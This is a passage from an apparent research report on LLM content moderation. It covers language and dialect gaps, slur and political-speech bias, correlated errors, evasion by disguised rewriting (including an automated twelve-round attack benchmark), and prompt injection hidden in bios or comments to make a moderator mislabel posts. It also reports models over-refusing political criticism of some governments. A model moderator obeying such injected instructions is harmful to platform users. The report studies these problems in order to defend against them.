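The French score is about 50 times what random ranking would achieve, and the Turkish score is about four times. Hate speech was nearly as common in Turkish as in French, so its rarity can't explain the gap. English did worse than French, Spanish and Portuguese, which suggests that the amount of available training text doesn't fully explain the differences either. Perspective API is a trained classifier, so the gaps may differ in size for foundation models.

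A platform can set a separate threshold for each language, which helps if a model ranks posts well but scores them too high or too low in one language. This would do little for Turkish, because the model ranks Turkish posts badly and no threshold can fix that. A platform can therefore list Turkish as a supported language and still moderate it poorly.

Poor detection also means more human moderators are needed. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, and people reviewed those at the top. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. With the staff Twitter reported, the simulated system meaningfully reduced exposure in English, French and German but had almost no effect in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Perspective API ranked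 tweets more accurately in Spanish and Portuguese than in English, so the shortfall in those two languages seems due more to staffing and tweet volume than to detection.

It is less clear whether Twitter's actual enforcement differed by language. Five months later, 26% of the hateful English tweets and 9% of the hateful Portuguese tweets were gone, but the samples contained only 58 and 32 hateful tweets. The differences across the eight languages were not statistically significant.

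Many languages have even less support. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews AfriHate, a 2025 project in which native speakers labelled hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages. Models' performance on these posts depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate team also notes documented cases in the Global South of platforms failing to moderate at all, and of keyword filters removing posts whose context made them harmless. Speakers of a poorly supported language can therefore face both unmoderated abuse and wrongful removals. Finding these errors takes annotators who know the language and the local culture, and the AfriHate team considers them necessary for meaningful measurement.

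### Dialects

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes one way safety work may worsen dialect errors. Developers filter harmful text out of their training data, and the filters disproportionately flag text written by or about minorities. The resulting model is trained on less text in these groups' dialects and may interpret them less accurately. The filters' mistakes can therefore affect a new model, even on a platform that never used the filters.

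The evidence that dialect affects moderation verdicts is thinner than the evidence on languages. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested four LLMs on hate-speech detection in English by adding explicit or implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity, including dialect. The markers flipped some verdicts, and how often depended on the ethnicity, the type of marker and the size of the model. A flip isn't always an error, since a speaker's identity can change what a slur means. The models tested are also old by now.

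A more recent experiment suggests that the problem goes beyond unfamiliar spelling. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested which personal traits models associated with dialect texts and with standard German texts in which each word had a 50% chance of being garbled. For every trait except friendliness, the bias was stronger against the dialect. The experiment did not test moderation, so it gives no estimate of how many posts dialect speakers would lose, but it gives platforms a reason to test the same message in standard and dialect versions.

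### Sensitive words in harmless sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tests how much the words for a group affect a moderation verdict, using 1.3 million English sentences built from templates. Each sentence made a hateful, neutral or positive statement about "all" or "some" members of one of 125 groups. Seven systems scored the sentences for hate speech from 0 to 1: four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API.

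On positive sentences without slurs, most systems, including all four general LLMs, averaged below 0.02, while Perspective API and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1. On this task, the general LLMs therefore narrowed a gap left by Perspective API, an older tool that tends to react to the mere mention of a group. But Mistral's service is also built on a language model, so replacing a classifier with an LLM does not guarantee the improvement.

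Some of the high scores are defensible. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. A platform that bans praise for hate groups would prefer Mistral's result.

The systems also disagreed sharply about sentences that combined praise with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." For anti-Black slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's moderation service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence. Such a model protects people from slurs presented as compliments, but it is also likely to flag members of the group who use the word among themselves.

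Across the seven systems, hateful sentences scored an average of 0.82 when they targeted groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, and 0.56 for both ideology and education. Part of this difference matches common platform rules, which protect people based on their race but often not their ideology. The differences between systems are harder to justify. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's, and those about Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's service and 0.59 on Perspective API.

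The services' verdicts can differ less than these scores do, because each service has its own threshold for flagging text. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that the threshold is about 0.63 for Mistral's service and about 0.40 for OpenAI's. They gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech so that they could measure the models' default leanings. Giving the models a platform's own policy might reduce the differences, and the successors of these 2024 models may have different leanings.

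### Reclaimed slurs and talk about slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested how well models recognise this, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs: one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. They tested GPT-4o, three small open-weight models, four specialised moderation systems and Perspective API. None reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Systems built for moderation performed about as well as those that were not.

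The annotators also often disagreed with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from these communities label the posts. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The models also did worst on the slur with the least agreement. Some of what looks like model error on these posts probably reflects the lack of a settled answer, although that doesn't help users whose friendly messages are removed.

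Whether a slur is acceptable can depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group it refers to. The annotators said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores were closer to the judgments about outsiders, which works against members of the group. A foundation model can also use the author's bio and the surrounding conversation, which may help. But a platform that wanted to apply different standards to insiders and outsiders would have to infer users' ethnicity or sexuality, and would sometimes be wrong.

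People who discuss or quote abuse face a similar problem. When Tonneau and colleagues examined the harmless tweets that classifiers had scored as most hateful, they found many that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. This error is especially likely to affect the targets of abuse, since they have the most reason to repeat what someone said to them. Profanity and aggression not directed at a protected group were a larger source of error, making up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

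### Political criticism

A model can also treat similar political views differently depending on the country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

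For each place, the prompts named four targets: a leader by name, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Two prompts asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The last two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to write a limerick depicting that violence. In March 2026, the Board ran every combination five times in English from an Australian internet address and obtained 13,524 responses.

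| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material, Llama 4 Maverick refused none about permissive places and 30% about restrictive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, although these do not apply to a user in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes on the ground that it would not write one against any political leader, but it wrote all five requested against Donald Trump.

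Restrictive laws may not fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board says it can't determine the causes, which could lie in the training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions.

The study tested writing, so its 34% does not estimate how many critical posts a model moderator would remove. Writing and moderation give a model different reasons for caution. Risk appeared in the model's stated reasoning for 57% of the responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive places. Danger to a protester may be a reason not to write a flyer, but it is not a reason to remove one already published. A model moderator also has to judge whether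 a post breaks a particular rule, and the platform's policy may explicitly protect criticism of governments.

The results show that some widely used models treat criticism of different governments differently, even when the request is worded the same way. The same associations could affect borderline decisions about whether a post is harassment or incitement. A model might also decline to judge a post at all. A platform can test for this by changing only the leader and the country in a set of lawful political posts and comparing how many the model flags. It would need to test in the languages its users write in, since the Board used only English.

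### When several platforms make the same mistake

A user whose post one platform wrongly removes can often publish it on another. This works less well if the platforms make the same mistakes. Suppose three platforms each wrongly remove 2% of harmless posts, and people submit the same million harmless posts to all three. If the errors are independent, the number removed everywhere is:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 8

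If the three platforms use one model and make identical errors, they all remove the same 20,000 posts. Each platform's error rate is 2% whether or not the errors are identical, so no platform could detect the overlap from its own figures.

The theory behind this concern is called algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal version to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet leave society worse off than noisier independent evaluators would, because everyone using the rule makes the same mistakes. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often systems built on shared components reject the same individuals.

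Using different models reduces this overlap less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. A second comparison, of 349 models on questions that usually had ten options, found 42% agreement, whereas random choice would give 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

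The 60% figure can't go straight into the calculation about removals. With only two possible verdicts, keep or remove, two models that are both wrong about a post must agree. What matters is how often a second model is wrong about a post that the first has already misjudged. Call this share *c*, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for the third platform as for the second. The number of posts removed everywhere is then 20,000 × *c*²:

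| Share of errors that each further platform repeats | Harmless posts removed by all three |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 8 |
| 10% | 200 |
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 20,000 |

Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each used an LLM to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 companies ranking at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the companies used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each company picked one of 20 LLMs at random, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and accurate models should agree about them, so not all of this exclusion is error.

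Real platforms almost certainly fall between the two extremes, though none of these experiments tracked the same harmless posts across live platforms. Some posts, such as a joke that uses a slur, are difficult for any model, so even unrelated models will share more errors than chance predicts. But platforms have different rules, thresholds and review procedures. The systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested gave very different scores to identical sentences, and in the ModerationBench tests two leading open-weight models usually, but not always, chose the same label. TikTok, Kuaishou and Meta also train models on their own moderation data, which should move them further from the identical case. Small platforms that buy the same service and keep its default settings are probably closest to the identical case.

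Platforms that share a model can also miss the same violations, so someone who finds coded wording that the model fails to flag can use it on all of them. One advantage of shared errors is that a developer can fix them on every platform at once by correcting the model.

### Who sets the rules in practice

Civil-society groups worry about the power that shared models give their developers, as well as about the models' errors. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for ECNL, Wisniak (2025) argues that a handful of companies could come to set the norms for speech worldwide. She says that most platforms adapt an existing foundation model instead of building their own, so they inherit the choices its developer made in training. Her example is content about Palestine, which moderation has disproportionately classed as terrorist. If a foundation model has learned this association, every platform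 that uses the model will silence pro-Palestinian users unless the platform corrects the bias.

One objection is that platforms adapt their models. Two platforms can give the same model different policies, so one that allows nudity will get different verdicts from one that bans it. Platforms can also fine-tune a model on their own decisions or combine models from several developers. Wisniak agrees with much of this. She accepts that fine-tuning can remove a bias, and she recommends that platforms use several LLMs.

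Platforms also relied on shared moderation systems before LLMs. Perspective API served many prominent platforms before Google began to retire it, and Chance and Chang describe a range of systems now competing to replace it. Moderation could become more varied if platforms choose different replacements.

Giving a model each platform's policy in a prompt works well when platforms want different rules and can state them, but less well when the model misunderstands the post. Chance and Chang could steer only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and even there, definitions affected the verdicts less than the explanations. In the alignment-inertia experiments, small models likewise kept some of their earlier leanings under a new policy. Two platforms with different prompts may therefore still wrongly remove the same joke between friends.

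Fine-tuning can correct these errors, but the platform first has to know about them and collect reliable examples. This is hardest for the groups most at risk, because their posts are a small share of the traffic and qualified annotators are scarce. Large platforms can pay for this work in their main languages, but small ones will often have to accept the model's biases or send posts from the affected groups to reviewers who understand them.

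## Rewriting harmful content so that people understand it and models miss it

People usually evade moderation by trial and error. When a platform removes a drug dealer's photo of blue pills, for example, the dealer can change the caption and post it again. If the new version stays up, he can use it as a template for later posts, and if not, he changes something else. The caption has to get past the platform's moderation and still make sense to buyers.

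The loop favours the evader even against an accurate model. If a model catches 90% of disguised versions and the dealer tries twelve, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the probability can be higher if the dealer learns from each removal, or lower if the model recognises the photo whatever the caption says.

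### Where human and machine understanding come apart

The simplest way to hide harmful content from a model is to change how a word is written. A language model processes text as tokens, and an odd spelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a person still recognises the word from its shape or by saying it aloud. Chinese words can be altered in many ways, because writers can replace many characters with others that sound the same and split many others into their parts.

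Leading models already cope with simple changes to letters or words in English. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three older methods of making such changes against thirteen moderation systems. The altered texts got past GPT-4o at most 10% of the time, but they got past ShieldGemma 2B, a small safety model, about 62% of the time. Visual layout is harder for models. *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) tested toxic words drawn as pictures made of ordinary characters, which a person can read as words but a model receives as lines of scattered symbols. These pictures got past every language model and moderation tool in the test, every time.

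Coded terms hide meaning without unusual spelling. A community agrees that a harmless word or emoji stands for a drug, a service or a group of people, and outsiders see only the ordinary meaning. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an emoji that stands for Jews because its name sounds similar. The post itself doesn't contain the coded meaning, so a model can only recognize it from its training data, its instructions or the surrounding conversation. Most people who use the emoji don't intend the coded meaning, so a platform can't simply ban it.

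Users can also split the meaning between text and image. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of "love the way you smell today", which is harmless alone but insulting beside a picture of a skunk. A system that checks the words and the picture separately finds nothing wrong with either. Many meme detectors also rely heavily on the text, which may be missing or deliberately obscured, according to *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026). Harmful short videos get through behind innocuous captions, according to *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* (Mustakim, Islam and colleagues, 2025).

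Finally, a poster can alter the image or sound itself. Researchers have long studied pixel changes that are too small for people to notice but change a model's classification. Online sellers tend to make cruder changes, and *EVADE* (2025) collects product text and images that sellers altered to get around platform rules while still misleading buyers. A moderator that receives only a transcript of the audio misses the tone of voice and any words the software transcribes incorrectly.

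All these disguises are meant to make a post look harmless. Hiding instructions to the model in a post is a different kind of attack.

### Twelve rounds of revision

Most tests of moderation models are static. They use a fixed set of posts and show whether a model recognises disguises that someone has already collected. In an adaptive test, the attacker can respond to the model's verdicts. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive test at Alibaba from 5,002 real posts on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had escaped moderation until a user reported it.

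A language model picked out posts with signs of deliberate disguise. Five professional moderators then recorded what each post meant and how its writer had hidden the meaning. The posts fall into five categories: advertising that lures users off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Software grouped posts with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts each.

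The attack on a cluster runs for twelve rounds, starting with a general instruction to disguise text. In each round, a model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current instruction. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason. Another model compares the rewrite with the original and rates how much of the meaning survives. A reflection model reads the verdicts, ratings and reasons and proposes a new instruction, which the software keeps only if it raises the cluster's score. One instruction has to work for the whole cluster, so the test favors reusable methods of disguise over a single lucky rewrite.

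For a cluster of *n* posts, the score is:

Score = (1/*n*) × Σ *bₓ* × *cₓ*

The bypass value *bₓ* is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite of post *x* and 0 if it blocks it. The preserved meaning *cₓ* ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from a rating *s* between 1 and 5, with *c* = (*s* − 1)/4. The score multiplies the two values, so a rewrite scores 0 if the moderator blocks it or passes it only because the harmful meaning is gone.

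Suppose a cluster has four posts. The moderator passes three of the rewrites, with preserved meaning of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and blocks the fourth. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.44. Jian and colleagues report a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of rewrites that the moderator passes and whose preserved meaning is at least 0.5. Here it is two out of four, or 50%.

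### What repeated attempts did to the models

Jian and colleagues tested seven leading models and six small ones. They also gave the leading models the original posts, using the same moderation prompts. The first column below shows the share of original posts that each model missed. The other columns show attack success rates after twelve rounds, for all posts and for two categories.

| Moderator | Originals missed | All posts, after 12 rounds | Abuse | Gambling and fraud |
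|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 95.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 89.8% |

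Rewriting roughly doubled the average miss rate. The static test ranked the models in nearly the same order as the adaptive one, so it is still an easy way to compare them, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a determined evader will succeed. In one cluster of posts that directed people to social media contacts, every leading model caught every original, but rewrites succeeded 94.2% of the time on average. Most of the increase in misses came in the early rounds of rewriting, and later rounds added little.

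Pornography was the easiest category to disguise, at 91.7% on average, compared with 82.2% for advertising that lures users elsewhere and 78.0% for spam. Abuse may be harder to disguise because a reader who has to decode an insult may not feel insulted, while buyers and gamblers have more reason to puzzle out a message. Models also differed widely within categories. GPT-5.5 was among the best on abuse and the worst on gambling and fraud, so a platform with a scam problem can't choose a model by its overall score.

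The attack succeeded against the small models 91.2% of the time on average. These were three open-weight models, each tested in its original form and after fine-tuning on 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a working platform, half of them harmful. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but the rate rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Training the models to give yes-or-no answers on ordinary posts evidently did little to prepare them for an attacker who adapts.

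### How much the 80% means

The 80.3% comes from unusually hard posts, so it doesn't estimate the share of harmful posts that get through on any platform. Even the original posts in the benchmark had all escaped some platform's moderation. All of them were in Chinese, which has many sound-alikes. The moderator saw only a single text, without the account behind it, and was instructed to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. That instruction can't explain the rise from 38% to 80%, since the prompts were the same in both tests, but a stricter prompt might have lowered both figures. With a stricter prompt, the moderator would probably also remove more innocent posts, which the benchmark doesn't include.

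The model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged whether each rewrite kept the harmful meaning. To check its judgments, Jian and colleagues had people review 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. The reviewers found harmful meaning in 84% of the rewrites the model had counted as successes and in 77% of those it had rejected for losing the meaning. The model was therefore poor at telling which rewrites had kept the harmful meaning.

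Jian and colleagues treat their success rate as a lower bound because the model rejected many rewrites that people could read. But people also rejected about one in six of the rewrites counted as successes. If the same proportions hold for the leading models, at least 67% of the posts (0.84 × 80.3%) became rewrites that got past the moderator with their meaning intact, and the figure could be as high as 82% if every remaining post also got through.

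A more basic problem is that the comparison model always had the original beside the rewrite, and the first instruction required only that a person who knew the original could connect the rewrite to it. Buyers see only the rewrite, so some of these rewrites may be less clear to them than to the comparison model.

Jian and colleagues also refined the attack's instructions on the same posts they used to measure its success. Their transfer test is a useful check on this. They submitted 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to the other two without further changes. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which was 66% to 73% of the success rate against the original target. These figures overstate transfer, because the same models missed 32% to 37% of posts that had not been rewritten. Compared with that baseline, rewriting posts for one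 model raised the success rate against another by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points.

### Tests in English and on video

Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in English. They placed short harmful sentences inside positive reviews of things such as hotels and films, and used formatting to draw the reader's eye to the harmful words. People follow the emphasis, but the input to a moderation system that reads plain text is mostly praise. The team first tested 108 formats on 120 people, then the best 21 on another 250.

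In the format that people read best, 92% of readers recognised the harmful message. GPT-4o caught 89% to 100% of the same kinds of sentences when they were undisguised, depending on the type of harm, but only 2% to 4% of the disguised ones. The best of the ten systems compared caught less than 17% of the disguised sentences in every category. When the attacker could try up to three formats, nearly everything got through, and at least 86% of readers had recognised the harmful message in each of those formats.

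The readers knew that the study involved harmful language, so they were probably more alert than people scrolling through reviews. In control surveys with only harmless texts, they reported harm about 3% of the time, so they were guessing in few of the cases where they recognized harm. The language models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were already old when the study appeared. But unlike the Chinese benchmark, this study measured what people could read without seeing the original.

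Models can also miss harmful content in video because they process only part of it. For *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Song and colleagues inserted violent, criminal or pornographic footage into 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models directly whether the videos contained it. The table gives the average share of videos in which the models missed the footage.

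| How the harmful footage appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for a few seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small, in a corner, throughout | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent, over the whole picture | 93% | 82% | 93% |

These failures result from how the models save computation. Many process only 8, 16 or 32 frames, however long the video is. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart. The models also compress each frame, which blurs small details near the edges. Even when the harmful image reaches the model, the component that writes the answer may make little use of it. Cao and colleagues tested one model's image-processing component separately and found that it recognised harmful footage much better than the complete model did.

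The models were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so larger ones may do better. Production systems can also use information besides the video itself. Kuaishou's moderation system, for example, uses viewers' comments, which are likely to mention something shocking. Cao and colleagues suggest checking random frames with an image model, which would help most with footage that stays on screen longer. They warn that the extra computation may make this impractical.

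### Rewriting becomes cheap

People were evading moderation long before language models existed, and people wrote the 5,002 disguised posts in the Chinese benchmark. Foundation models reduce the effort each new attempt takes. Inventing a disguise that readers would understand used to require someone who knew the language, the slang and the platform's conventions. In the benchmark, software did this without human involvement. A cluster has about 22 posts on average, so twelve rounds produce around 260 rewrites, along with a written instruction that anyone can reuse on similar posts.

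The attack's success depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded 73.0% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B, and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or wrote a harmless version for about 79% of requests. Gemini missed 37.1% of the harmful content before any rewriting, so twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen helped the attacker very little. Each model also judged whether its own rewrites preserved the original meaning, so some of these differences may come from some models judging more strictly than others.

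Refusals like GPT-5.5's protect platforms only if no other capable model will rewrite the content. Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it is less cautious, and evaders can make the same choice. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, they also leave no record with a provider. The same tools can write new harmful posts in bulk, but they are useful even to a dealer who has only one message to disguise.

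### What defences achieve and cost

**Adversarial training** means training a moderator on disguised posts as well as plain ones. Alibaba's Yuvion Team (2026), in *Yuvion LLM*, did this with two of the Qwen3 models. The training had several stages, which also taught the models policy knowledge and rewarded them for correct and well-reasoned decisions. For the larger model, the results were as follows:

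| Test | Qwen3-32B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of platform posts, F1 | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| The same, spam only | 75.7% | 57.2% |
| Adaptive attack, average of bypass × preserved meaning (lower is better) | 27.7% | 20.6% |
| Harmless chatbot requests wrongly flagged | 2.91% | 0.18% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, accuracy | 81.0% | 79.9% |

The adaptive attack became about a quarter less effective, and general ability fell slightly. This was a bigger improvement than the Chinese benchmark's fine-tuning achieved, probably because the training material included disguises, but most of the vulnerability remained. GPT-5.4 scored 22.3% on the same attack, so a strong general model protected nearly as well. Spam detection got much worse. The team says that some ordinary shopping comments look like spam, which makes that category unreliable for every model.

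The false-alarm figure comes from ordinary requests to chatbots, so we can infer little from it about wrongful removals of posts. Since the same team trained the model and designed the attack, an outsider's disguises might work better. The training will also have to be repeated, because evaders will look for disguises that the new model hasn't seen.

**Text normalisation** converts unusual characters, spacing and formatting to a standard form before the model reads the post. It costs little and should work well against look-alike letters. It can't restore a meaning that depends on slang, and it helps less against mixed texts like those of Yang and colleagues. Against Perspective API, mixing harmful words into harmless text succeeded about 70% of the time without special formatting, and the best formatting raised this to 99%, so removing the formatting would leave much of the problem. Some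 emphasis, such as capital letters, also survives normalisation, and about 80% of readers still recognised the message when capitals were the only emphasis. A vision-language model given an image of the post as readers see it might do better, but it would cost more per post.

Yang and colleagues say that fine-tuning older classifiers on the disguised texts can reduce the attack's success, but warnings added to a model's prompt don't generalise well. Changing a system's threshold helped little and made it less accurate on ordinary content.

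**Updated slang lists** cover terms that appeared after the model's training ended. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) supplies a set of rules, compiled while experts labelled its posts, that a platform can give the model as outside knowledge. Under policy-as-prompt, a platform can add a new code word in minutes, but finding the word takes longer because someone has to follow the communities that invent such words, in every language the platform serves.

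Evaders also notice when a word stops working. In the Chinese benchmark, when a moderator kept blocking rewrites, the reflection model received a list of substitutes that moderators already recognised, with instructions to abandon them. A list of known substitutes therefore works best against people who copy old ones. Innocent people use the same words, so the moderation model should also be instructed to look for other signs of a violation.

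**Account behaviour** is harder to disguise than a caption. Rewriting a post doesn't change the account's age, its earlier posts, how fast it posts or where it sends customers. Meta's model moderator already receives some of this information. Using it could greatly change the success rates above, but neither the Chinese benchmark nor the English study measured this effect. Relying on it would also put innocent people under suspicion, such as new users with no account history. A determined seller can also buy an established account.

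**Limits on repeated attempts** make it harder to keep rewriting a post until the model misses it. If a platform slows or suspends an account after several removals, the dealer can't run twelve rounds from that account. Yang and colleagues mention such limits as a reason to study attacks that need few attempts, but they don't test the limits. Their results suggest that even three attempts can be too many to allow. Honest users would also run into these limits, particularly if the model keeps misreading their dialect or jokes.

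An evader can also practise on a different model and post only the versions that get past that model. If half of those also get past the platform's model, as in the transfer test, three independent attempts give a 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Running an unmodified open-weight model gives a platform stable verdicts, but it also makes practice easiest, because the evader can download the same model and test posts in private. Fine-tuning the model or keeping the policy prompt secret should make this practice less reliable.

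User reports remain valuable because evaders can't hide the meaning from the people they want to reach. Every post in the Chinese benchmark was found through user reports. Reports work better for abuse and scams than for drug sales, where the people who understand the post may welcome it.

### Explaining removals without coaching evaders

When a platform removes a harmless post, the user needs to know why in order to correct a misunderstanding or appeal. CyberWell lists better explanations among the possible benefits of LLMs. But a specific explanation also helps people evade moderation. A drug dealer learns little from "this post sells drugs," but if he is told "we removed this post because of the second emoji," he knows what to change.

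The attack in the Chinese benchmark used this kind of help, since the reflection model received the moderator's reasons after every round. It also received the verdicts, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. The English attack needed only the verdict, safe or unsafe, and defeated nearly every system within three attempts. Hiding the reasons would not have stopped it.

Hiding the verdict as well would interrupt the loop more effectively. A platform could quietly show the post to fewer people, or wait before acting so that the evader can't tell which change mattered. But users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and a delayed removal leaves the harmful post up longer. An evader can also check from a second account whether a post is visible.

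A reasonable compromise is to tell every user which rule the post broke and how to appeal, while withholding the confidence score and the list of suspicious features. Sometimes this will tell an honest user too little. For example, someone who used a reclaimed slur among friends may not understand a notice about "hate speech" unless it identifies the word. The platform can give that detail during an appeal, when a reviewer can also see the account's history, and it can reveal less to accounts that keep submitting variants of a removed post. It would also need to limit what an AI support assistant reveals when answering follow-up questions, because an evader could ask about one word at a time.

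## Attacks on the moderating model through hidden instructions and tampered training data

Some attackers put instructions to the model in a post's text or images, rather than rewording the post to hide its meaning. This attack, called prompt injection, works when the model treats the content it is reviewing as instructions. Others tamper with the model's training data so that it later gives wrong verdicts.

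### Rules and posts in one input

A model moderator is vulnerable to prompt injection because it receives the platform's rules and the user's post as one sequence of tokens. Markers usually show where the rules end and the post begins, but nothing forces the model to treat them as a boundary. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains that a prompt has no strict separation between instructions and data, so the model has to infer which is which. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks through uploaded documents to the same cause.

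A trained classifier assigns each post a score and has no instructions for a post to override. If a post includes a sentence telling the classifier to approve it, the classifier scores that sentence with the rest of the text. People can still evade a classifier by rewording their posts.

Suppose the platform in the pill example uses gpt-oss-safeguard, a text-only moderation model that OpenAI released in October 2025. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a set-up in which the written policy goes into the system message, the part of the input reserved for the operator. A short instruction tells the model to end its reply with one of two labels, violation or safe. The platform's software then adds the caption, any text read from the photo, the seller's bio and the comments under the post. The seller has put an instruction to the reviewer in his bio, where buyers are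 unlikely to notice it.

If the attack works, the model labels the post as safe and the photo stays up. The instruction might instead make the model refuse to answer, or reply in a format that the platform's software can't read. The post then has no verdict, and it stays up if the software treats a missing verdict as a pass.

The same method can harm another user. A seller could write an instruction in a comment under a competitor's lawful listing to make the model label the listing a violation. Any system that reads comments, as Kuaishou's does, takes in text that the post's author didn't write.

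### Success rates in the laboratory

The most detailed recent test concerns phishing sites, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. The task resembles moderation because the model judges material that an adversary controls. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built login pages imitating ten well-known brands. They made 2,000 versions of these pages, each with one of 25 messages to the model in one of eight places. Adding messages to copies of 25 real phishing pages produced another 225. Without the added messages, the models had recognised all of the pages as phishing.

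The table shows how often each model failed to return the correct verdict when a page contained a message. The basic prompt asked only whether the site was phishing, and the detailed prompt explained what to inspect.

| Model | Imitation pages, basic prompt | Imitation pages, detailed prompt | Real pages, basic prompt | Real pages, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
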